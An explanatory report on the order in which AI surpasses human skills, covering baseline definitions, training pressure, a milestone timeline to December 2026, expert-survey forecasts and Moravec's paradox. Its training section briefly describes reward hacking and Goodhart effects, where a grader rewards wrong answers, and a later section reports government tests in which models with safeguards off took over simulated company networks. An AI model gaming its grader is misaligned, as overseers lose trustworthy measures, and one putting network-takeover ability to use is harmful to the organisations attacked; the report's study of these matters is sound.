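# Which human skills AI surpasses first, and whether training pressure predicts the order

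## What does it mean for AI to surpass a human skill, and what is optimisation pressure?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems surpass people at some skills earlier than at others. A model may answer graduate science questions better than scientists do but have trouble using an unfamiliar website. Researchers call this unevenness the jagged frontier. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence on general-purpose AI, describes systems that reach expert level on professional and scientific examinations but still fail at some basic tasks.

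Several theories try to explain the order in which AI surpasses human skills. According to one, a model should surpass people first at the skills that its training puts under the most optimisation pressure. People have used this theory to predict that AI will become superhuman early at mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. A post on the forum LessWrong used it to predict early superhuman persuasion, because models are trained on human approval. Testing these predictions requires more precise definitions of "surpass" and "optimisation pressure" than ordinary usage provides.

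### What counts as surpassing people

An AI surpasses people at a skill when it does better than a stated group of them on a stated task under stated conditions. That group's measured performance is the human baseline. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which analyses claims about artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI with the full range of human mental abilities), finds that the decisive weakness of "better than humans" is that it doesn't specify which humans. Whoever makes the claim can, without saying so, choose a group that the AI beats.

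The human baselines in use differ widely. On many benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, "superhuman" means only that a model beats average human accuracy, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026). *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses a well-educated adult as its baseline. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes testing a representative sample of adults who finished at least upper secondary school and reporting the percentage of them that a system outperforms. An earlier scheme from the same company, Google DeepMind, compares systems only with skilled adults, so a system that translates Finnish better than most adults could still rank below every translator. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), this scheme rates a system "competent" at the 50th percentile of skilled adults, "expert"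 at the 90th and "exceptional" at the 99th.

Even comparisons with experts need scrutiny. In *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) compare results from two kinds of test. Leading models had reached 85 to 88% on GPQA Diamond, a set of doctoral-level science questions on which experts in the field average about 70%. But in tests of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by themselves, the best managed 50 to 70% of human performance. The researchers attribute part of this contradiction to the choice of tasks and of human participants, who are often students or collaborators chosen because they are easy to recruit.

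The same people can beat an AI or lose to it depending on the time and tools they have. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists diagnosing published medical cases among the tasks where AI has passed expert level, but the doctors in that comparison were generalists working without search. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) tests whether models can build AI agents, and it gave people more help. Two people attempted each task under a soft limit of four hours, and they could use a programming assistant running Claude Opus 4.8, the same model that powered the automated system they were compared with. That system did worse than the better of the two people on most tasks, but it might have beaten them if they had worked without the assistant.

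Burnell and colleagues call for giving humans and AI identical instructions, answer formats and tools, and measuring speed separately. That is a sensible rule for comparing abilities, though anyone who uses a system also gets its speed. The difference matters in cases such as a persuasion study covered by the newsletter Import AI (2026), where coached experts matched an AI restricted to human speed and human-length messages.

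Whether an AI system counts as having a skill depends on how often it must succeed. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a running record from METR, a research organisation that tests AI, states the success rate it uses. It defines a model's time horizon as the length of task, in hours of a human expert's work, at which the model succeeds at a given rate. GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model of August 2025, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at a 50% success rate. At 80%, its horizon was 25 minutes, less than a fifth as long, as tdko noted in *tdko's shortform*. These rates are averages across tasks, and a model's chance of success can differ widely between tasks of similar length. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

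METR gives no horizon for 99% success because estimating one would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. Long horizons are also hard to measure, which has become a problem with newer models. Since May 2026, METR has warned on its page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

The definition also depends on whether AI must surpass people on tests or in real work. METR's tasks have clear instructions and success criteria that a program can check. The skilled professionals who set the human times had about five years' experience on average but were new to each project, so their times are closer to a freelancer's than to those of an employee who knows the code. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks and that their performance dropped substantially under holistic scoring. Test results often seem to overstate practical usefulness,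 a pattern the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls an "evaluation gap", so a claim that AI surpasses people in real work needs evidence from that work.

### Two definitions and one contract

The LessWrong post calls an AI "nearly superhuman" at a skill when it is faster than 99% of people and more accurate than 80% of them. Its author admits that the numbers are arbitrary. They are meant to describe the point at which the median person would do better to give the task to the AI, especially in a hurry, but an expert might still outperform it. Because the comparison is with people in general, the standard is low for any skill that few people practise. Most adults cannot do calculus, so beating 80% of them at it is much easier than beating 80% of them at recognising a face.

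Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research organisation Forethought, uses four levels:

- the median person
- the median professional at their own job, such as a salesperson making sales
- the best people, such as Henry Kissinger or Zhou Enlai at diplomacy
- "genuinely superhuman", which means meaningfully better than the best people in several important dimensions

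Linch wrote the levels for persuasion and places present AI between the lowest two, but they also fit other skills. They include no figures for speed or accuracy, so the level an AI is assigned depends a good deal on how one defines "better".

In an invented example, a contract-review system judges 85% of clauses correctly and takes a minute per contract. A typical lawyer judges 80% correctly and takes an hour. The best lawyer judges 95% correctly.

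| Standard | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Median person | Surpassed | Most people have no training in contract law |
| Median professional | Surpassed | 85% against 80%, in a sixtieth of the time |
| Best people | Not surpassed | 85% against 95% |
| "Nearly superhuman", among all people | Almost certainly met | Few people could match either the speed or the accuracy |
| "Nearly superhuman", among lawyers | Open | The answer depends on how widely lawyers' scores vary |

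The verdict is open because we can't tell from an average what share of lawyers the system beats. For example, if lawyers' scores follow a bell curve around 80% with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, the system is more accurate than about 84% of lawyers and qualifies. If the standard deviation is 7 points, it is more accurate than only about 76% and does not qualify.

If the client needs every clause of a twenty-clause contract to be right, and mistakes are independent, the system succeeds on about 4% of contracts, the typical lawyer on 1% and the best lawyer on 36%. The system still outperforms the typical lawyer, but the client can't rely on either. With a second hour or the system's help, the typical lawyer might get more than 85% of clauses right. All these figures cover only marking clauses, scored against an answer key, whereas a lawyer at work also has to find out what the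 client wants and argue with the other side.

### How a model acquires its skills

The systems discussed here are mostly large language models, which are programs that produce text. Their behaviour depends on a vast set of numbers called weights, and training is the process of adjusting them.

In pretraining, a model reads very large amounts of text and predicts each next token, which is a word or part of one. After each prediction, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make the correct token more likely. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Developers select the text, but they don't choose each skill the model learns from it. A model that learns to predict court judgments, recipes and arguments also learns something about law, cooking and arguing. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's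 *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) gives a reason to expect progress to slow near the top of the human range. A model that learns from human writing can copy people's best techniques, but once it has caught up with them, it has no better human examples to copy.

Later stages use reinforcement learning, which scores the model's attempts and makes high-scoring ones more likely. In training on human feedback, the scores are based on people choosing the better of two answers to the same request. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 mentions paid workers who do this "preference selection". People cannot score every attempt in a long training run, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict their choices.

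Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, give the standard mathematics. The reward model assigns each answer a number r, and the predicted chance that people prefer answer A to answer B is

1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

Equal numbers mean an even chance, and a lead of one point means a 73% chance. The language model then trains to make

(average r) − β × D

as large as possible, where D measures how far it has drifted from its starting point and β sets the price of drifting. A small β lets training chase the score harder.

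In training on checkable rewards, a program scores the model's work, for example by running its code against a set of tests or comparing its final number with an answer key. OpenAI states that its reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, learn to reason through reinforcement learning. With automatic scoring, nobody has to read each attempt, so computing power and the supply of problems limit how much training is possible. But the checker covers only part of what the developer wants. As Wang and colleagues point out, a lucky guess with invented reasoning can earn the same mark as a sound derivation.

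### The three parts of optimisation pressure

Optimisation pressure is how strongly training pushes a model towards a particular skill. It depends on the number of graded attempts, how accurately the grade measures the skill, and how much of the gain carries over to real tasks. Theorists often use the term more narrowly. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026), for example, ties pressure to how aggressively a system searches for high scores and treats the quality of the scoring separately. The wider sense suits a question about skills because strong training on an inaccurate grade may not produce the skill.

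Attempts are hard to count meaningfully because they differ in how much a model can learn from them. A pass-or-fail attempt yields at most one bit of information, and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative estimates that each attempt may take 10,000 tokens, or more than a million on long tasks. Pretraining offers about three bits per token for most of its course. These figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and one bit about exactly the task that matters may be more useful than many bits from a hurried comment on a message board.

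The grade is a stand-in for the skill, and under Goodhart's law a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a small worked example. A model can give five answers. It starts by giving a worthless one half the time, and the average true quality of its answers is 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. The best answer has a true quality of 0.9. The grade is mostly sensible, but it ranks two poorer answers, worth 0.4 and 0.1, above the best one. As optimisation moves the model towards high-graded answers, average true quality rises to about 0.67, because the worthless answer is graded low. Further optimisation lowers it to about 0.40, as the model settles on the answers whose grades are too high.

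Strong pressure does not always end this way. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) reviews results showing that the outcome under extreme pressure depends on where the highest scores come from. More pressure keeps helping if those scores come mainly from excellent answers, but it stops helping and can do harm if they come mainly from large errors in the grade. A grade can also measure one skill more accurately than another. For example, a client's approval of legal advice is a better guide to whether the advice sounded convincing than to whether it was correct. The LessWrong argument about persuasion starts from this difference.

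Carry-over is the hardest part to judge in advance. Suppose the contract-review system trains on a million graded clauses from commercial leases. The gain might stop at leases, or it might extend to employment contracts or even negotiation. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative conjectures that reinforcement learning builds depth in the topics developers choose and spreads less widely than pretraining did. It gives the example of an earlier agent that was superhuman at Go but could not play tic-tac-toe against a child.

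These three parts help organise the question, but they have no common unit and do not add up to a measured quantity. Developers do not publish most of the relevant figures. They usually leave out even the length of their training attempts, and Anthropic's document names the kinds of data and paid work used in training without giving amounts. Training methods also change from model to model. OpenAI reports improvements for GPT-6 Astra that range from the mix of pretraining data to the grading during reinforcement learning. Outsiders can still say that programming is easy to grade automatically and that comforting the bereaved is not. They have to base such judgements on what is known about training, before they look at the results. If they infer strong pressure from the fact that a model became good at something, no order of events could contradict their theory.

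## In what order has AI overtaken people so far, and was it the order experts expected?

AI passed the best human players at draughts, chess and Go between the 1990s and 2017, and it caught up with trained people at sorting photographs around 2015. Doctoral-level science questions and the leading mathematics competition for school students followed in 2024 and 2025. During 2026, AI systems did research calculations in theoretical physics, took over simulated company networks without help, and solved mathematical problems that people had tried and failed to solve.

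AI researchers had expected a different order. In a 2016 survey reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), respondents expected laundry folding 28 years before the Putnam, a hard mathematics competition for undergraduates, and 38 years before mathematical research. AI reached the mathematics decades earlier than they forecast, while laundry folding is behind their forecast.

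### The record up to December 2026

| Date | Task | Human baseline | Conditions | Who judged the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1990s | Draughts | Best players | Specialised program | The rules of the game |
| About 2006 | Chess | Highest-rated player | Specialised program | The rules of the game |
| About 2015 | Sorting photographs (the ImageNet test) | A trained person | Fixed list of categories | Answer key from outside researchers |
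| 2017 | Go | Best players | Specialised program | The rules of the game |
| 2018 | StarCraft II, a strategy video game | One strong professional | Comparison depends on how fast the program may give commands | The rules of the game |
| 2024 | Graduate science questions (GPQA) | Experts in the field: 65%, or 74% without slips they recognised themselves | Leading model scored about 88% | Answer key from outside researchers, score from the developer |
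| 2025 | International Mathematical Olympiad | Gold-medal standard | 35 of 42 points, in ordinary language and within the time limit | Competition officials |
| 2025 | Diagnosing 304 difficult published cases | 21 physicians, averaging 20% | System scored 80 to 85.5%; physicians had no search engine or colleagues | The developer |
| September to November 2026 | Famous open problems in mathematics | Every mathematician who had tried | Amount of human guidance varied | Mostly proof-checking programs |
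| October 2026 | 50 research calculations in theoretical physics | About a day's work for a world expert, by estimate | 49 right in a single run, with web search | Outside researchers |
| December 2026 | Taking over a hard simulated company network | A fixed goal, not a human score | Safeguards off, no active defenders | A UK government institute |

The dates cover both chess and Go programs, which could do little else, and general-purpose language models, which produced most of the later results. The list is also weighted towards tasks with an agreed score. Persuasion has no such score, so it is harder to say when AI overtakes people at it.

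### From beginner to best

AI Impacts, a group that studies AI progress, has estimated how long machines took to go from beginner level to the level of the best humans. Chess took about 49 years, according to its *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess*. The count seems to start from a 1957 program with a beginner's rating of about 800, though AI Impacts warns that its sources for the program are not very reliable.

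The end of the climb is just as debatable. Counting 49 years from 1957 puts it at about 2006, but IBM's Deep Blue had already beaten the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match in 1997, which would make the climb 40 years long. Chess programs kept improving, and by July 2020 the best was rated 3558, about 700 points above Kasparov's 2851. If the two rating scales were comparable, a player of Kasparov's strength could expect to score fewer than two points in a hundred games against it.

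AI took more than 30 years to cross the range of human performance in Go, from before 1987 until 2017, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020). It also took over 30 years in draughts (AI Impacts, 2020).

StarCraft is a less complete case. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (2020) finds that AI took about 21 years to go from beginner to high professional level. That period ends in 2018, when Google DeepMind's AlphaStar beat MaNa, a strong professional who seems to have placed 13th in that year's championship circuit. AI Impacts points out that the win doesn't make AlphaStar the stronger player in general. AlphaStar would also compare less well if it couldn't give commands faster than a person can.

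Progress was much faster in image classification, where AI Impacts found that programs took three years to go from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one. That gap in skill is smaller than the one between a beginner and a world champion, since nobody makes a career of sorting photographs into ImageNet's categories.

AI has overtaken people even faster in recent years. When researchers built GPQA in late 2023, the best model scored 39%, and within about a year leading models had passed the experts. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, models usually go from well below expert level to at or above it in one to two years.

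The newer intervals begin partway up the human range, so comparing them with the 49 years for chess doesn't show that progress has become 25 or 50 times faster. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* set out to answer the AI Impacts question for several more skills but largely abandoned the attempt, partly because researchers had tested some programs only against experts. Without scores for beginners, nobody can say when a machine passed them.

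In mathematics, an AI system reached the gold-medal standard for school students in July 2025, and another solved one of the subject's most famous open problems about 14 months later, in September 2026. Few people get from the first level to the second in under a decade. The comparison is rough, because the two systems came from different companies and competition problems differ from research.

A newer project, *Mapping AI capabilities to human expertise*, places models on a scale of human skill levels using benchmarks that people of known expertise have also taken. One contributor says a "domain expert" rating means that the model was at least as accurate as experts who had limited time. The scale covers technical and scientific tests, and according to the project, a model rated at expert level could not necessarily replace experts at work.

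### Examinations and diagnosis

Of the cases in 2024 and 2025 where AI overtook people, the Olympiad result has the strongest evidence. The problems were new, so they could not have been in any model's training data, and the organisers certified the score. The conditions changed as much as the score from the year before. In 2024 two Google DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, scored 28 of 42, which is silver-medal standard, but human experts first had to translate the problems into a formal language, and the systems needed days of computing. In 2025 the company's Gemini Deep Think scored 35. It read the problems and answered them in ordinary language within the contestants' time limit.

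In 2025, AI passed the gold-medal standard, which about one contestant in twelve meets. The contestants are school students, so the result put AI among the best young competitors but did not show how it compared with professional mathematicians.

GPQA's human baseline is more demanding because it consists of specialists. Leading models have passed it, even after excluding the errors that the specialists recognised as slips. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, audited the harder part of the test and found most of its questions valid, so bad questions are unlikely to explain the lead. However, the models' developers produced many of the headline scores.

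The medical comparison has the widest gap in the table and is the hardest to interpret. A team affiliated with Microsoft tested a Microsoft system on case conferences from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which the journal picks because they are hard to diagnose. The generalists in the comparison could not look things up or ask colleagues, as doctors would with a difficult case at work. The system's 80% or more is impressive on its own, but the physicians' 20% is a poor guide to what doctors can do. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* discounts the result for these reasons.

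### Physics and company networks in 2026

For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked specialists for the hardest unpublished problems in their areas that had a checkable answer. Most of the 50 problems involve applying known techniques to a new case. One involves adapting a published calculation about black holes in five dimensions to find a similar quantity in four. A physicist who co-wrote the original work needed about a day to do this, and the researchers estimate that before modern AI agents, the few other people able to solve the problem would have needed several days.

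OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, working alone with web search and programming tools, solved 49 of the 50 problems at an average cost of about $2.30 each. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 solved 46, and the better of two models with openly published weights solved 27. Without web search, Astra's score fell to 46, which suggests it had memorised much of the literature.

Astra failed only one problem, which was to find the equation for a given curve, and no other model solved it either. At first Astra seemed to have made several more mistakes, but the specialists then found subtle errors in their own solutions, and Astra's answers matched the corrected ones.

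The 50 problems were new and the graders were from outside, but no panel of physicists attempted the problems. The human baseline is the researchers' estimate that a world expert would need about a day or less for a typical problem. The researchers also ran each agent only once, and answers may have leaked because some contributors had used AI to work out their solutions.

Astra's lead over people depends on whether it is compared with a single physicist or with the best specialist on each problem. The researchers doubt that any physicist could attempt more than a fraction of the 50 problems, so Astra is well ahead of any individual across the whole set. They conclude that the leading agents' calculations match those of world experts on each problem, and that some models "may have already surpassed the best human researchers". Both conclusions apply only to concrete calculation. Autonomous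 agents had not yet produced a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics, where people still choose the questions.

During 2026, AI models went from completing part of a simulated attack on a computer network to sometimes completing all of it. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, builds simulated company networks and has models try to take them over. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first to finish a 32-step attack on one of them, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, and the next best model completed 16. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second to finish the attack and that the network had no active defences.

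In December the Institute published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, which reports results for its hardest network. Both models took over the network in every completed run, at a median cost of $168 for the newer model. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never done so. The Institute had switched off the models' safeguards, no defenders were active, and an error in the set-up gave the models some extra access at the start.

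Results are more mixed in tests on real software and hardware. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that evaluates models' hacking ability, covers challenges in which a model must find unknown flaws in real systems. Astra solved 39% of the "hard" challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the "elite" tier above.

All these figures compare models with a target and with one another. Showing where the models fall in the human range would require results from skilled human attackers on the same targets under the same conditions. The December result is therefore good evidence that models improved quickly, but weaker evidence than the physics or Olympiad results that they have overtaken people.

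### The open problems of autumn 2026

In mathematics the human baseline became the whole profession. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven Millennium Prize Problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. The problem asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. The proof shows that they can: a smooth outside force can drive the speed of the fluid to infinity. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, Live Science reported that month in *Why would you ruin your career?*

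On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger result on the same problem. The same day Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and limits how much the number of primes below any given number can differ from a known estimate. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes both announcements.

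Four days later OpenAI released solutions to two of the main open problems in optimisation, the mathematics of finding the best choice under constraints. The researcher Sophie Huiberts described them that month in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved!* One solution is a method for linear programming, which is used to plan things like deliveries and production. The number of arithmetic steps in the method stays manageable however many digits the numbers have. The other solution disproves the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which concerns how many edges one must follow to get from one corner of a many-dimensional shape to another.

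AI had human help with some of this work. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge steered the search from a simpler setting towards one where two ideas might work together, and he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The Riemann proof therefore shows what a strong mathematician can do with a model. The first Navier–Stokes solution comes closer to unaided AI, though Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work. In some other cases, people contributed little. For example, Chandra and colleagues mention agents that solved open problems for people with no formal mathematical expertise.

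The developers' involvement matters less for these results because a program can check a proof no matter who wrote it. Alpöge published his proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for mathematics that lets a computer verify each step. A day later, independent mathematicians reported that several separate checkers had accepted it. OpenAI's proofs for Navier–Stokes and the Hirsch conjecture also have Lean versions.

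Developers publish the problems their systems solve but no matching list of the ones they tried and failed to solve, so these announcements don't give a success rate. AI can now clearly do some mathematics that no person had managed, but it is less clear how often it would succeed on unsolved problems that someone else picks.

### What AI researchers had predicted

The 2016 survey drew 352 replies from researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. They estimated when 32 milestones would become feasible, with each milestone put to a random subset of as few as 24 people. Another round followed in 2022. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest round, from October 2023, in which 2,778 researchers took part and each milestone received around 250 estimates.

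The dates below are those by which respondents, taken together, saw an even chance of success.

| Milestone | 2016 survey | 2023 survey | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a typical shop worker | About 2022 | By 2033 | Overdue on the 2016 date |
| Beat the fastest runners over 5 km with a two-legged robot | About 2028 | By 2033 | Neither date has arrived |
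| Write a novel or story good enough for the *New York Times* bestseller list | About 2049 | By 2033 | Hard to score |
| Match the best Putnam entrants | About 2050 | By 2033 | Reached about 2025 |
| Routinely prove theorems fit for top journals, and choose them too | About 2060 | About 2045 | Partly reached |
| Solve a long-standing open problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem | Not in the survey | About 2050 | Reached in 2026 |
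| Do the whole job of an AI researcher | 2096 to 2140, depending on respondents' region | Earlier than in the 2022 survey | Not reached |

The largest forecasting errors are in mathematics, and in all of them AI succeeded earlier than expected. In late 2023 respondents expected AI to take about 27 years to solve a problem of Millennium Prize difficulty, and it took three. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its DeepSeekMath-V2 model had scored 118 of 120 on the 2024 Putnam exam, where the best human score was 90. Those problems had been public for almost a year, but the Olympiad gold and the proofs of 2026 are further evidence of AI's mathematical ability, so the 2016 forecast of about 2050 for the Putnam was a quarter of a century too late.

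The milestone for mathematical research requires a system to come up with publishable theorems itself and prove them routinely, without help. The autumn results answered questions that people had asked long before, so a strict judge could call the milestone unmet, even though AI has now proved results that would be among the most important any journal could print.

Robots have progressed more slowly than expected. Survey respondents in 2016 predicted that robots would be able to fold laundry in under six years. A decade later, robots succeed at only 12% of real household tasks, according to Stanford AI Index figures cited in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*. Whether AI can write a bestseller is harder to judge, because a place on the list depends on publicity as well as the writing, and there is no agreed test for "good enough".

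The survey's record looked better in early 2023, before its long-range forecasts for mathematics had failed. *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"* (2023) compared the predictions with events up to that February and found slight evidence that the experts knew which areas would advance fastest. Text generation and coding had advanced faster than they expected, and game playing and robotics more slowly. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, another 2023 review of the survey, gives somewhat different dates for the forecasts, such as 2066 for research-level theorems, but the order is the same.

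Researchers moved many dates earlier as AI improved. Zhang, Dreksler, Anderljung and colleagues (*Forecasting AI Progress*, 2022) resurveyed 2016 respondents in late 2019 and found that several of their near-term forecasts had moved earlier. Between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, among respondents who named years for set probabilities, the date for writing a bestseller moved about six years earlier and the date for doing an AI researcher's job moved about 22 years earlier. The date for publishable theorems hardly changed between those rounds, but by 2023 it was about 15 years earlier than in the 2016 survey.

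In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked respondents to name an occupation likely to be among the last that machines could take over completely. The most common category was "Computer and Mathematical", which includes the respondents' own profession. It received 91 answers, ahead of the sciences with 77 and healthcare with 56. These answers may yet prove right, because whole occupations are harder to automate than single tasks, but they fit poorly with the order in which AI has mastered tasks.

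Persuasion was not among the 2016 milestones. The closest was retail salesperson, a job that respondents gave an even chance of being automated by 2031.

### How much the wording mattered

Small changes in the wording of a question shifted the forecasts by many years. The surveys asked half of the respondents to name the year by which a milestone would have a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of being reached. The other half gave the probability that it would be reached by fixed dates, such as 10 or 20 years ahead. Both versions ask for the same information, but in 2023 people who named years gave machines an even chance of outperforming workers at every task within 17 years, while the answers of people who gave probabilities put that point 34 years away. The published dates give the two versions equal weight.

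Asking about "occupations" instead of "tasks" had an even larger effect. The combined 2023 forecast gave an even chance that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but every occupation only by 2116. The researchers call the gap surprising, since an occupation is made up of tasks, and they don't know its cause. The gap was similar in 2016, when the forecasts were 45 years for all tasks and 122 years for all occupations. The 2016 forecast for tasks also varied with where respondents had been undergraduates. It was 30 years among those who had studied in Asia and 74 among those who had studied in North America.

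Wording probably explains only part of the errors about mathematics. If the same twofold gap applied to the 27-year forecast for a famous open problem, the half with the shorter forecasts would have said about 18 years, or 2041, which is still 15 years too late.

AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) counts a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could, if it chose, do it within a year. This definition biases the scoring of forecasts, because it is easier to confirm that a milestone was reached early than that it is late. A single proof shows that a mathematical milestone was feasible, but the absence of a laundry robot is much weaker evidence that one is infeasible, since a laboratory might be able to build one and not bother. The errors in the robotics forecasts are therefore less certain than those in the mathematical forecasts.

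An even chance by 2050 also allows for an earlier arrival, so one early surprise would not prove the respondents wrong. The Putnam and the open problems were both early surprises, but they are not independent, since progress on one probably brought progress on the other.

The general forecasts barely changed between 2016 and 2022, then moved 13 years earlier in the next survey. In the 2016 survey, the forecast was an even chance of machines outperforming people at every task by 2061. That date was 2060 in the 2022 survey and 2047 in the 2023 survey. ChatGPT came out between the last two. By October 2025, AI Impacts had published a new analysis of the 2023 data and an explanation of that survey's methods, but had not published a new survey.

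More recent forecasts still often underestimate AI where it is moving fastest. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best model to score 14% on a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on the problems from one calendar quarter, though scores may be lower on later sets.

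Forecasts over a single year have done better. According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the combined predictions of people surveyed at the start of 2025 were about right for that year's benchmark scores. The same people underestimated how fast AI companies' revenue would grow.

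## Do the skills that evolution shaped longest fall last?

Researchers surveyed in 2016 expected robots to fold laundry decades before AI could do mathematical research, but the opposite happened. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, had described this pattern, which AI researchers call Moravec's paradox, in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He wrote that computers could fairly easily match adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but that it was "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and movement.

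In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) recalled the shock of the early 1970s, when researchers first attached cameras and robot arms to their computers. Programs that only reasoned did about as well as first-year university students, but the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks on a table. He estimated that an average computer of 1991 was a million times better than a person at arithmetic, about equal at chess or proving theorems, and a million times worse at perceiving and moving in the real world.

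His explanation was evolutionary. For hundreds of millions of years, survival depended on seeing and moving, so natural selection made the brain very efficient at both. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and people are still poor at it. They don't notice, because until recently they had nothing better to compare themselves with. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) likewise argues that playing chess far better than people do is not a difficult computation, but that human brains are badly suited to it.

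In *When will computer hardware match the human brain*, Moravec (1998) used the explanation to predict an order. He pictured human abilities as a landscape that computers slowly flood, with arithmetic and memorisation in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and movement, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the highest peaks.

Moravec's dates were much less accurate. The 1991 essay expected robots to climb stairs, clean bathrooms and tune up cars between 2000 and 2010. In March 2026, Quanta Magazine's *Why Do Humanoid Robots Still Struggle With the Small Stuff* asked two roboticists whether leading humanoid robots could handle any stairs or doorway, and neither thought the problem was fully solved. Moravec had based his dates on computing power, expecting affordable computers to match the brain in the 2020s. By some estimates a single AI chip now matches it,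 which suggests that robots lack something else.

### Erdil's argument from the size of the genome

A skill's evolutionary age alone cannot explain how hard it is for machines. Basic communication is old, but computers exchange information far faster than people do. Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, uses this example in *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (2024) to argue that Moravec's explanation needs more detail. Erdil starts from how much information the brain and the genome can hold.

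The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells. Storing the strength of each one in a single byte would take about 100 terabytes. Erdil puts the human genome, with its 3 billion letters, at about 400 megabytes. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, allows up to a gigabyte, but even that is 100,000 times too small to list every connection's strength. The genome has room only for a general design, such as the brain's layout, its rules for learning and some basic instincts. In Erdil's account, evolution is therefore like designing a network and its training method, while the training itself happens during each person's life.

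Erdil (2025) then estimates the size of that training in *What AI can currently do is not the story*. Each synapse fires between 1 and 100 times a second, so the brain performs roughly 10^14 to 10^16 operations a second. A 30-year-old has lived for about 10^9 seconds, which gives 10^23 to 10^25 operations in total. According to Erdil, the largest AI training runs passed 10^24 operations around 2023. They also use much more data than a person takes in.

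Erdil attributes differences in performance to computing power, data and algorithms. If machines have at least as much computing power and data as people, and people still do many things better, the brain must have better algorithms for those things. Its algorithms aren't better for everything, since a language model can read 50,000 words in ten seconds and then answer complex questions about them.

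The brain's best algorithms should be for skills that are both old and valuable. Natural selection improves designs slowly, and it acts strongly only on skills that affect survival and reproduction. Seeing and moving meet both conditions, but abstract reasoning is too new. Basic communication is old enough, but Erdil thinks selection for it was weak until human culture took off, because an animal gains little from communicating well when the rest of its species can't.

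This argument may underestimate how much the genome can pass on. Zador starts from the same mismatch in size and concludes that most animal behaviour is innate. A colt can walk within hours of birth, and deer mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dig burrows like those of their biological parents.

Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, tested whether a small set of instructions could encode a skill. They trained one network to read handwritten digits and a much smaller one to reproduce the first network's connections. With 322-fold compression, the rebuilt network read 94% of digits correctly before any further training, compared with about 98% for an ordinary trained network. With 1,038-fold compression, it read 79% correctly, where guessing would give 10%.

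The gap between brain and genome is about a hundred times wider than that, so the experiment can't show how much skill people inherit. Erdil's predicted order depends little on how much they do. If people inherit some skills nearly ready-made, those are likely to be old ones, and machines would be even further behind on them.

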